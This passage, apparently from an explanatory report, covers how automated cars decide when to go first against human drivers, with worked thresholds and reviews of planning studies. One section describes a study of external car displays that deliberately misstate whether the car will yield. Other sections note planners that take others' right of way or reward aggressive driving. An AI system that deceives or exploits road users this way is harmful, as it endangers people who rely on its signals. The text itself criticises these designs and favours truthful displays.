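The last row is the weakest, because a drone that finds other aircraft only by their signals can't tell when one that isn't transmitting has failed to avoid it. A ship's crew can watch the other ship, and an automated car can measure whether the driver behind is slowing down. Giving an agent priority over people it can't detect removes that check, so only the other aircraft's pilot can prevent a collision.

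## Methods for setting how assertive a car is

Legal caps on imposed braking rule out some moves, but companies still have to decide when their cars should go first within those limits. Let *p* be the probability that the other road user yields, *B* the time the car saves by going first and *L* the loss if the other road user doesn't yield. If waiting counts as zero, going is better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

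$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose going first saves 5 seconds and the company counts a crash as a loss of 100,000 seconds. A car that can't stop once it has committed will crash if the other driver doesn't yield. It should therefore go only if *p* exceeds 100,000 / 100,005, or about 0.99995, which means fewer than 1 driver in 20,000 would fail to yield.

Now suppose the car can still brake after it starts to move. If the other driver keeps coming, the car stops and loses 2 seconds. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that it fails to stop in time and crashes, which adds 10 seconds to the average loss. *L* is then 12, and *p* only has to exceed 12 / 17, or about 0.71.

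Even a very high chance that other drivers will yield can't easily make up for a car being unable to stop if they don't. A car that can't stop loses an average of 95 seconds by going even if 999 in 1,000 drivers yield, while a car that can stop gains an average of 1.6 seconds even if only 8 in 10 do.

The retreat has to be reliable, though. If braking failed once in 1,000 times, *L* would be 102 and the threshold about 0.95. In the earlier merging example, 72% of drivers let the car in, but a faulty model predicted 96%. Because that prediction is above the threshold, the car would go, and it would lose about 25 seconds per attempt on average.

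The rule also doesn't account for what the other person loses, so a car that followed it with perfect predictions would exploit people whenever doing so saved time.

### Edging forward to find out

Inching forward, as described earlier, can improve the car's estimate of *p*. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed a planner that keeps an estimate *b* of the probability that the driver is attentive rather than distracted, and chooses actions that maximise

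$$r=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the planner gains from actions that reveal something about the driver. The last term is the usual reward for driving well, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose 90% of drivers are attentive. When the car edges into their lane, 95% of attentive drivers slow down, but only 10% of distracted ones do. If a driver slows, the chance that they are attentive rises to about 99%, and if they don't, it falls to 33%. If the car stays in its lane and both kinds of driver keep driving as before, it can't tell which kind a driver is any better than it could at the start.

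In simulations, the car nudged into a neighbouring lane, braked slightly in front of a following driver and inched into a junction. It identified distracted drivers more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook them for attentive ones. The active method also did better in a user study in which some drivers were using phones. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) likewise found in simulation that probing worked better than passive learning. Both methods assume that the driver's character stays the same while the car tests it.

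An attentive driver won't necessarily yield. In the model used by Sadigh and colleagues, an attentive but aggressive driver speeds up when the car noses in. Braking in front of a driver to test whether they're paying attention is also most dangerous when they aren't. The researchers say more work is needed to find out whether people would accept this kind of probing. The always-yielding car in the New York experiment crept forward too, and drivers couldn't tell what it was going to do.

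Probing also works only if the other driver notices it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) tested how drivers in a simulator decided whether to overtake when an automated car was approaching. Even braking at 5 metres per second squared for 2 seconds, which cut the oncoming car's speed by 36 km/h, had no significant effect on which gaps drivers accepted or how quickly they decided. The drivers may have been too far away to see the change, or the simulator's display may have been too coarse to show it. Motion is probably more useful at close range. The study cites earlier research in which drivers responded to how an oncoming vehicle moved at a narrow passage.

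### Keeping a retreat open

Because a retreat lowers the threshold so much, a car should put off the moment when it can no longer stop. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts in *t*_r seconds and brakes at *a*, that moment comes

$$t=t_r+\frac{v}{2a}$$

seconds before it would reach the other driver's path. With a half-second reaction and braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is 1.75 seconds at 10 metres per second and about 1.1 seconds at 5. The slower car can watch the other driver until later in the encounter, which helps because people often reveal late whether they will yield. But the other driver may also think that the slower car is giving way.

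A planner can keep the option of backing off by preparing a separate continuation for each way the other driver might respond. For a left turn, the car could roll forward to just short of the oncoming lane, then continue if the oncoming driver has slowed down and stop if not. The first part of the plan is the same in both cases, so the planner has to choose a speed and position from which either continuation is safe.

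*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) uses a planner of this kind that looks 5 seconds ahead. The planner considers four branches, because the other driver may start out intending to go or to yield, and may then change their mind or not. Across the branches, the probability of coming within one and a half car lengths of the other car must be at most 2%. This is less alarming than a 2% chance of a crash, because cars can be that close without colliding and the planner keeps updating its plan.

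A branching plan doesn't help with a response that the designers left out, such as a driver yielding and then changing their mind. Adding responses also quickly increases the computation required. If a driver could choose between two actions at each of five moments, the planner would have to prepare 32 branches.

### Persuading the other driver to yield

He and his colleagues wanted their car to change drivers' decisions as well as respond to them. In their simulation, two cars approach a junction from about 20 metres away, and whichever first reaches a line before the crossing point has the right of way. The simulated driver infers from the automated car's movements whether it means to go, and may then decide to yield despite having intended to go first.

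The table shows how often the automated car went first when the driver initially intended to go. Each row covers 1,000 runs. "Willingness" is the probability that the driver switches when the car appears to be going.

| Driver's actual willingness | Willingness assumed by the car | Car went first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Car doesn't try to persuade | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
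| 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

Lowering the assumed willingness from 98% to 95% turned a car that usually went first into one that never did. At 95%, the assumed chance that the driver won't switch is 5%, above the planner's 2% safety limit. An engineer who slightly changes a prediction could therefore make a car much more assertive by accident.

Greatly overestimating the driver's willingness made less difference, and there were no collisions in any run. This is probably because the simulated driver can reconsider repeatedly. A driver with a 30% chance of switching at each step has an 83% chance of having switched after five. A driver looking at a phone doesn't get those chances, so the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the method is safe.

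No people took part in the tests. The car's reward also does not account for the other driver's lost time, so the method finds ways to win priority whether or not the car should have it.

### Trusting a prediction less when it fails

A prediction that is right about most people can be wrong about the person in front of the car. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed that a robot should trust its model less when a person does something the model considered unlikely. They start from the exponential formula described earlier and multiply the value of each action by a number β:

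$$P(u)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(u')}}$$

*Q*(*u*) is the model's estimate of how much action *u* is worth to the person. When β is high, the robot predicts that the person will take the action with the highest *Q*. When β is near zero, it treats all the actions as about equally likely. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities every time it sees what the person does.

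In the earlier example, braking was worth 3 more to the driver than carrying on. The predicted chance of braking is 95% if β is 1 and 57% if β is 0.1. Suppose the car initially assigns a 90% probability to β being 1, and the driver carries on.

| | Belief that β is 1 | Predicted chance of braking next |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 91% |
| After one step without braking | 50% | 76% |
| After two steps without braking | 10% | 61% |

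With the threshold of 0.71 from the earlier example, the car would stop trying to go first after the second step. But the predicted chance of braking can't fall below 57%, however long the driver keeps going, so the method makes the car less certain about the driver without ever leading it to conclude that this driver won't yield.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and simulating a small drone flying near them. The method made little difference when people walked straight to a place that was in the drone's model. When they stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model, the drone almost always kept a safe distance, while drones with a fixed β came closer. It also reached its destination sooner than the fixed-β drones. When people walked to a place that wasn't in the model, the drone was several seconds faster than the fixed-β drones and kept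 about the same distance from people.

The evidence doesn't transfer easily to driving. The simulation replayed recorded walks, so people couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that they don't. That assumption is cautious, but it means the tests can't show whether people would give way. The drone also aimed to keep the chance of a collision below 1%, but it estimated the risk of a whole path using only the risk at its most dangerous moment. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the true total would be nearly 10%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it.

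*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses a similar update with two confidence levels, high and low. At high confidence, the robot uses the original prediction. At low confidence, it allows for a wider range of actions by the person, and the designers choose how wide. That choice partly determines how assertive the robot is with someone it has misjudged.

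### Counting the other driver's costs

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, built on the best-response planner described earlier and added a charge for any cost that the car's plan imposes on the other driver:

$$C=C_{\text{self}}+\lambda\max\left(0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\right)$$

*C*_self is the car's own cost, *C*_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and *C*_H^alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight λ sets how much the difference between the driver's two costs counts in the car's planning. The car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative.

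A similar charge can go into the rule for going first. If yielding costs the other driver *D* seconds, the car should go when

$$p>\frac{L}{B-\lambda D+L}$$

provided that *B* is larger than λ*D*. With *B* at 5, *L* at 12 and *D* at 3, a weight of 1 raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.86. With a weight of 2, the charge is larger than the time saved, so the car should wait even if the driver is certain to yield.

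In simulated lane changes, a higher weight on courtesy made the car leave a larger gap, so the driver behind braked less. When that driver was going slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. At a left turn, the courteous car waited for the oncoming driver to pass, while the selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake.

The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. Sun and colleagues simulated a driver turning right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. The courteous car yielded when they measured how much worse off the driver was than if the car weren't there, or than if it did all it could to help. It went first when the alternative was the car continuing as it was, because going first then left the driver no worse off. Under this last comparison, a car that approaches fast enough to make people wait can be rated perfectly courteous.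 A fairer alternative would depend on the right of way, so that the car is penalized for delaying a driver who has priority but not for using its own priority.

Courtesy towards one driver can also harm another. In one simulation, an automated car with another car behind it had to use the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction. When the weight on courtesy was high enough, the automated car backed up to block the car behind until the oncoming driver had passed. The researchers say this may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to everyone at once remains difficult.

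Sun and colleagues also fitted their model to 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway and tested it on 53 others. With the courtesy term included, the planned paths were closer to what people had done and left more room for the driver behind. This suggests that people consider the inconvenience to other drivers, though some may leave more room because they are worried about being hit. Designers could give courtesy the weight that fits human driving, but Sun and colleagues doubt that this is always what people want from a car. They suggest that the weight could be higher when nobody is on board.

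### A driver who can't see the car

Courtesy won't help if the other driver hasn't noticed the car. *Safe, efficient and socially-compatible decision of automated vehicles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 530 accidents in China involving interactions between vehicles and attributed about 22% to blind spots. Half of those involved heavy trucks. The researchers then designed a car that estimates how likely a truck driver is to see it and gives some weight to the driver's interests.

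The researchers had 24 people drive a simulated truck towards a junction without signals, where an automated car arrived at about the same time. They compared their method with one that considered only safety and speed, and with RSS, the formal safety model described earlier. They counted an encounter as dangerous if the vehicles arrived so close together that emergency braking would take over.

| Decision method | Encounters | Dangerous encounters | Second vehicle stopped completely |
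|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and speed only | 71 | 15 | 0 |
| RSS | 68 | 11 | 16 |
| Visibility and the driver's interests | 68 | 6 | 3 |

In one encounter, the RSS car had priority and didn't brake. The truck driver didn't slow down either, and the two vehicles reached the crossing point 0.02 seconds apart, with the car in the driver's blind spot. Under the RSS principle that right of way is given, not taken, the car should have braked. The version of RSS in the experiment either left out this principle or responded too late.

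The difference between 11 and 6 dangerous encounters could be due to chance. The new method also changed two things at once, so the results don't show whether the estimate of visibility or the concern for the driver helped more. The estimate has the clearer purpose, because a car that detects it is in a driver's blind spot shouldn't rely on that driver to yield, whatever the driver's character.

### Planning for drivers who like risk

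Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, tried to predict who will yield from how they have been driving. Their program watches a driver for 5 seconds and calculates an aggressiveness score from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and zigzagging. It converts the score into a risk parameter θ, and assumes that the driver judges an uncertain cost Ψ as

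$$J=\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta\Psi}\right]$$

θ is positive for a driver who dislikes risk and negative for one who likes it. Suppose that going first will cost a driver either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A neutral driver treats this as a cost of 5, a driver with θ at 0.5 treats it as about 8.6, and a driver with θ at −0.5 treats it as about 1.4. If waiting costs 3, the neutral driver will wait and the risk-seeking driver will go. A planner that modeled every driver as neutral would rely on the risk-seeking driver to yield.

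In simulation, the planner yielded to aggressive drivers and kept further away from them. Assuming that drivers were neutral produced an error of up to 10% in the smallest distance between the vehicles. That error was only about 4 centimetres, so this isn't much evidence of a safety benefit.

They also showed 27 people one aggressive and one cautious path from the planner, and 26 correctly picked out the aggressive one. This shows that the risk parameter changes how a simulated car appears to drive, but it doesn't show that the program can judge a real driver. The human drivers in the tests used a keyboard. The program also applied what it had learned in one simulator to a merge in another, so nobody could respond to the resulting plan.

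Like the angle for social value orientation, the score may be a poor guide to what a driver will do in a particular encounter. Even if the score is accurate, having every automated car yield to aggressive drivers would make aggressive driving a reliable way to get priority, although yielding is sensible in any one encounter.

### An auction that favours aggressive drivers

*GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) made this preference for aggressive drivers an explicit rule. At a junction, roundabout or merge, the program scores each driver's aggressiveness over 5 seconds and treats the scores as bids in an auction. Drivers then go in order from the highest bid to the lowest. Two drivers almost never have the same score, so the order is clear and nobody has to wait for someone else to decide.

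In simulations of GamePlan with ten vehicles, Chandra and Manocha report collisions in 0.6% of runs and deadlocks in 0.2%. When half the drivers were aggressive, GamePlan's collision rate was 0.8%, compared with 8.3% for an auction using money and 15.9% when vehicles went in order of arrival. The comparison favours GamePlan, which always puts impatient drivers first, because the researchers assume that these drivers will go out of turn if they don't get priority.

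They argue that the auction doesn't encourage cautious drivers to become aggressive. If a driver bids higher to move from second place to first, their benefit changes by

$$\Delta u=(v-b)\left(\frac{1}{t_1}-\frac{1}{t_2}\right)$$

where *v* is how much the driver values going early, *b* is the bid they have to beat, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times at which drivers in the two positions get through. Suppose a patient driver has a value of 2, the rival's bid is 5, and the times are 4 and 8 seconds. The patient driver gains 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 from going earlier but has to pay 5 × 0.125 = 0.625, so pretending to be impatient doesn't pay.

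Nobody collects that payment in GamePlan, as someone would in an ordinary auction. The payment stands for the extra risk of going first, and there is no reason that risk should equal the rival's bid. If the other drivers follow the order and wait, the risk may be close to zero. If so, the patient driver gains 0.25 while taking almost no extra risk.

The program also can't detect pretence, because it defines the value a driver places on going early in terms of how aggressively they drive. Someone who speeds up and zigzags for 5 seconds to go earlier looks the same to it as someone who is impatient. So the proof that drivers do best by bidding honestly doesn't show that they do best by driving calmly.

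The real-world demonstration involved three drivers. With the auction, a cautious driver leaving a driveway let an aggressive one pass. Without it, the aggressive driver and a different, neutral driver both stopped and lost 8 seconds. This isn't enough to conclude that the auction made the difference, because there was only one encounter of each kind and the pairs of drivers differed.

A priority rule would also have broken the tie without rewarding anyone for driving badly. GamePlan assumes that no such rules apply, so if a company used it where they do apply, its cars might give an aggressive driver someone else's turn. In ordinary traffic, the other drivers wouldn't know the order, so an automated car could control only its own place in it and would mostly use the auction to decide when to back down.

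### Displays that misstate what the car will do

A car could also influence who goes first by showing other drivers a message on an external display, a type of external human-machine interface (EHMI). In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) asked whether a false message could ever make an encounter safer. They studied 484 recorded encounters in Shanghai between a car turning left and a car going straight, and calculated what would happen if the car going straight were automated and had a display.

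Using their model, they found 40 encounters (8.3%) in which a false message would increase the time between the two cars passing the same point. In 12 of these, the automated car signals that it will go but then yields. The other driver, who was going to turn first anyway, speeds up to get clear. In the other 28, the automated car signals that it will yield but then goes. The other driver still prefers to wait and brakes harder to pass behind the automated car, expecting it to slow down.

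A false promise to yield is much more dangerous than an empty threat to go, because it can draw someone into the car's path. The researchers count a deception as successful only if the model predicts that the driver will still wait. But the model correctly predicted 83.3% of the recorded encounters, so if it is equally accurate here, it would be wrong about the driver in about 1 encounter in 6.

Liu and colleagues also tested displays on 24 drivers in virtual reality, 12 of whom didn't know the messages might be false. The average time between the two cars was 2.80 seconds without a display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that could deceive, so a truthful display accounted for most of the improvement.

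The researchers point out that for six of the twelve drivers, the time rose from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the one that could deceive. If all twelve count equally, the overall averages imply that it fell for the other six, from about 3.62 seconds to 3.21. Chance variation would produce this pattern if the researchers had picked out drivers whose times were short with the truthful display. If false messages were as rare as in the Shanghai encounters, many of the drivers may not have seen one.

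The other twelve drivers had been warned that the display might be deceptive. They rated their trust in the truthful display at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 8.3 among the drivers who hadn't been warned. They and the automated car also took longer to get through the junction than they had with no display. The warning had this effect even when every message was true, so a company that occasionally used false messages could make its true ones less useful.

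Even slight distrust of the display would be enough to stop drivers relying on it. In the example at the start of this section, someone who can't stop once committed needs to be more than 99.995% sure that the other side will yield. A message that is false one time in 1,000 falls far short of that. Exaggerated threats to go would also lose their effect as drivers tested them and found that the car backed down.

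Liu and colleagues say they don't mean to advocate deception. Their results support truthful displays more than deceptive ones, because truthful displays produced most of the benefit without giving people a reason to ignore them.

### Checking whether people yield as predicted

All these methods depend on estimates that can be wrong, so a company needs to check the estimates against what people do. In each contested encounter, the software can record the estimated chance that the other person will yield, before the car moves, and then record whether they did. If the estimates are well calibrated, people should yield in about 90% of the encounters where the software predicted a 90% chance.

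An overall check can hide serious errors. Suppose the software predicts a 90% chance of yielding in 1,000 encounters. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Road user | Encounters | Yielded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 800 | 744 | 93% |
| Pedestrians | 150 | 126 | 84% |
| Cyclists | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The total matches the prediction exactly, but a car that needs *p* above 0.71 shouldn't have gone ahead of the cyclists. Companies should make the same comparison for each place, because customs differ, and include attempts the car abandoned.

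These checks are much easier when the car can retreat. Without a retreat, a company would need about 60,000 comparable encounters without a single failure to be reasonably sure that more than 99.995% of people yield. It would probably never collect that many for one junction. With a retreat, 200 encounters could be enough to check a threshold of 71%. If people yielded in 160 of them, the true rate would probably be between 74% and 86%, which is above the threshold.

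Companies also need to measure how hard people brake. Suppose that after a software update, the share of drivers who yield rises from 90% to 92%, but the share of those who have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared rises from 2% to 7%. Judged by the yield rate alone, the car would seem to be predicting people better or communicating more clearly, but the increase in hard braking suggests that it is forcing more of them to give way. Average braking might barely change if most drivers brake only slightly, so the company should look at the hardest braking.

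A company should repeat the checks after every software change, even one that isn't meant to affect assertiveness. Waymo's cars began driving past school buses after an update to how they predicted other road users' intentions. In the simulation by He and colleagues, changing one estimate from 98% to 95% reversed who went first. The company could keep the old version running on some cars in the same places, so that changes in weather or traffic don't distort the comparison. It should check again some weeks later, once people have had time to notice the change.

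Calibration checks can't detect exploitation, because a car can correctly predict that pedestrians will wait and still take their right of way. To detect it, the company would also have to record who had the right of way and count how often the car went first when someone else had it.
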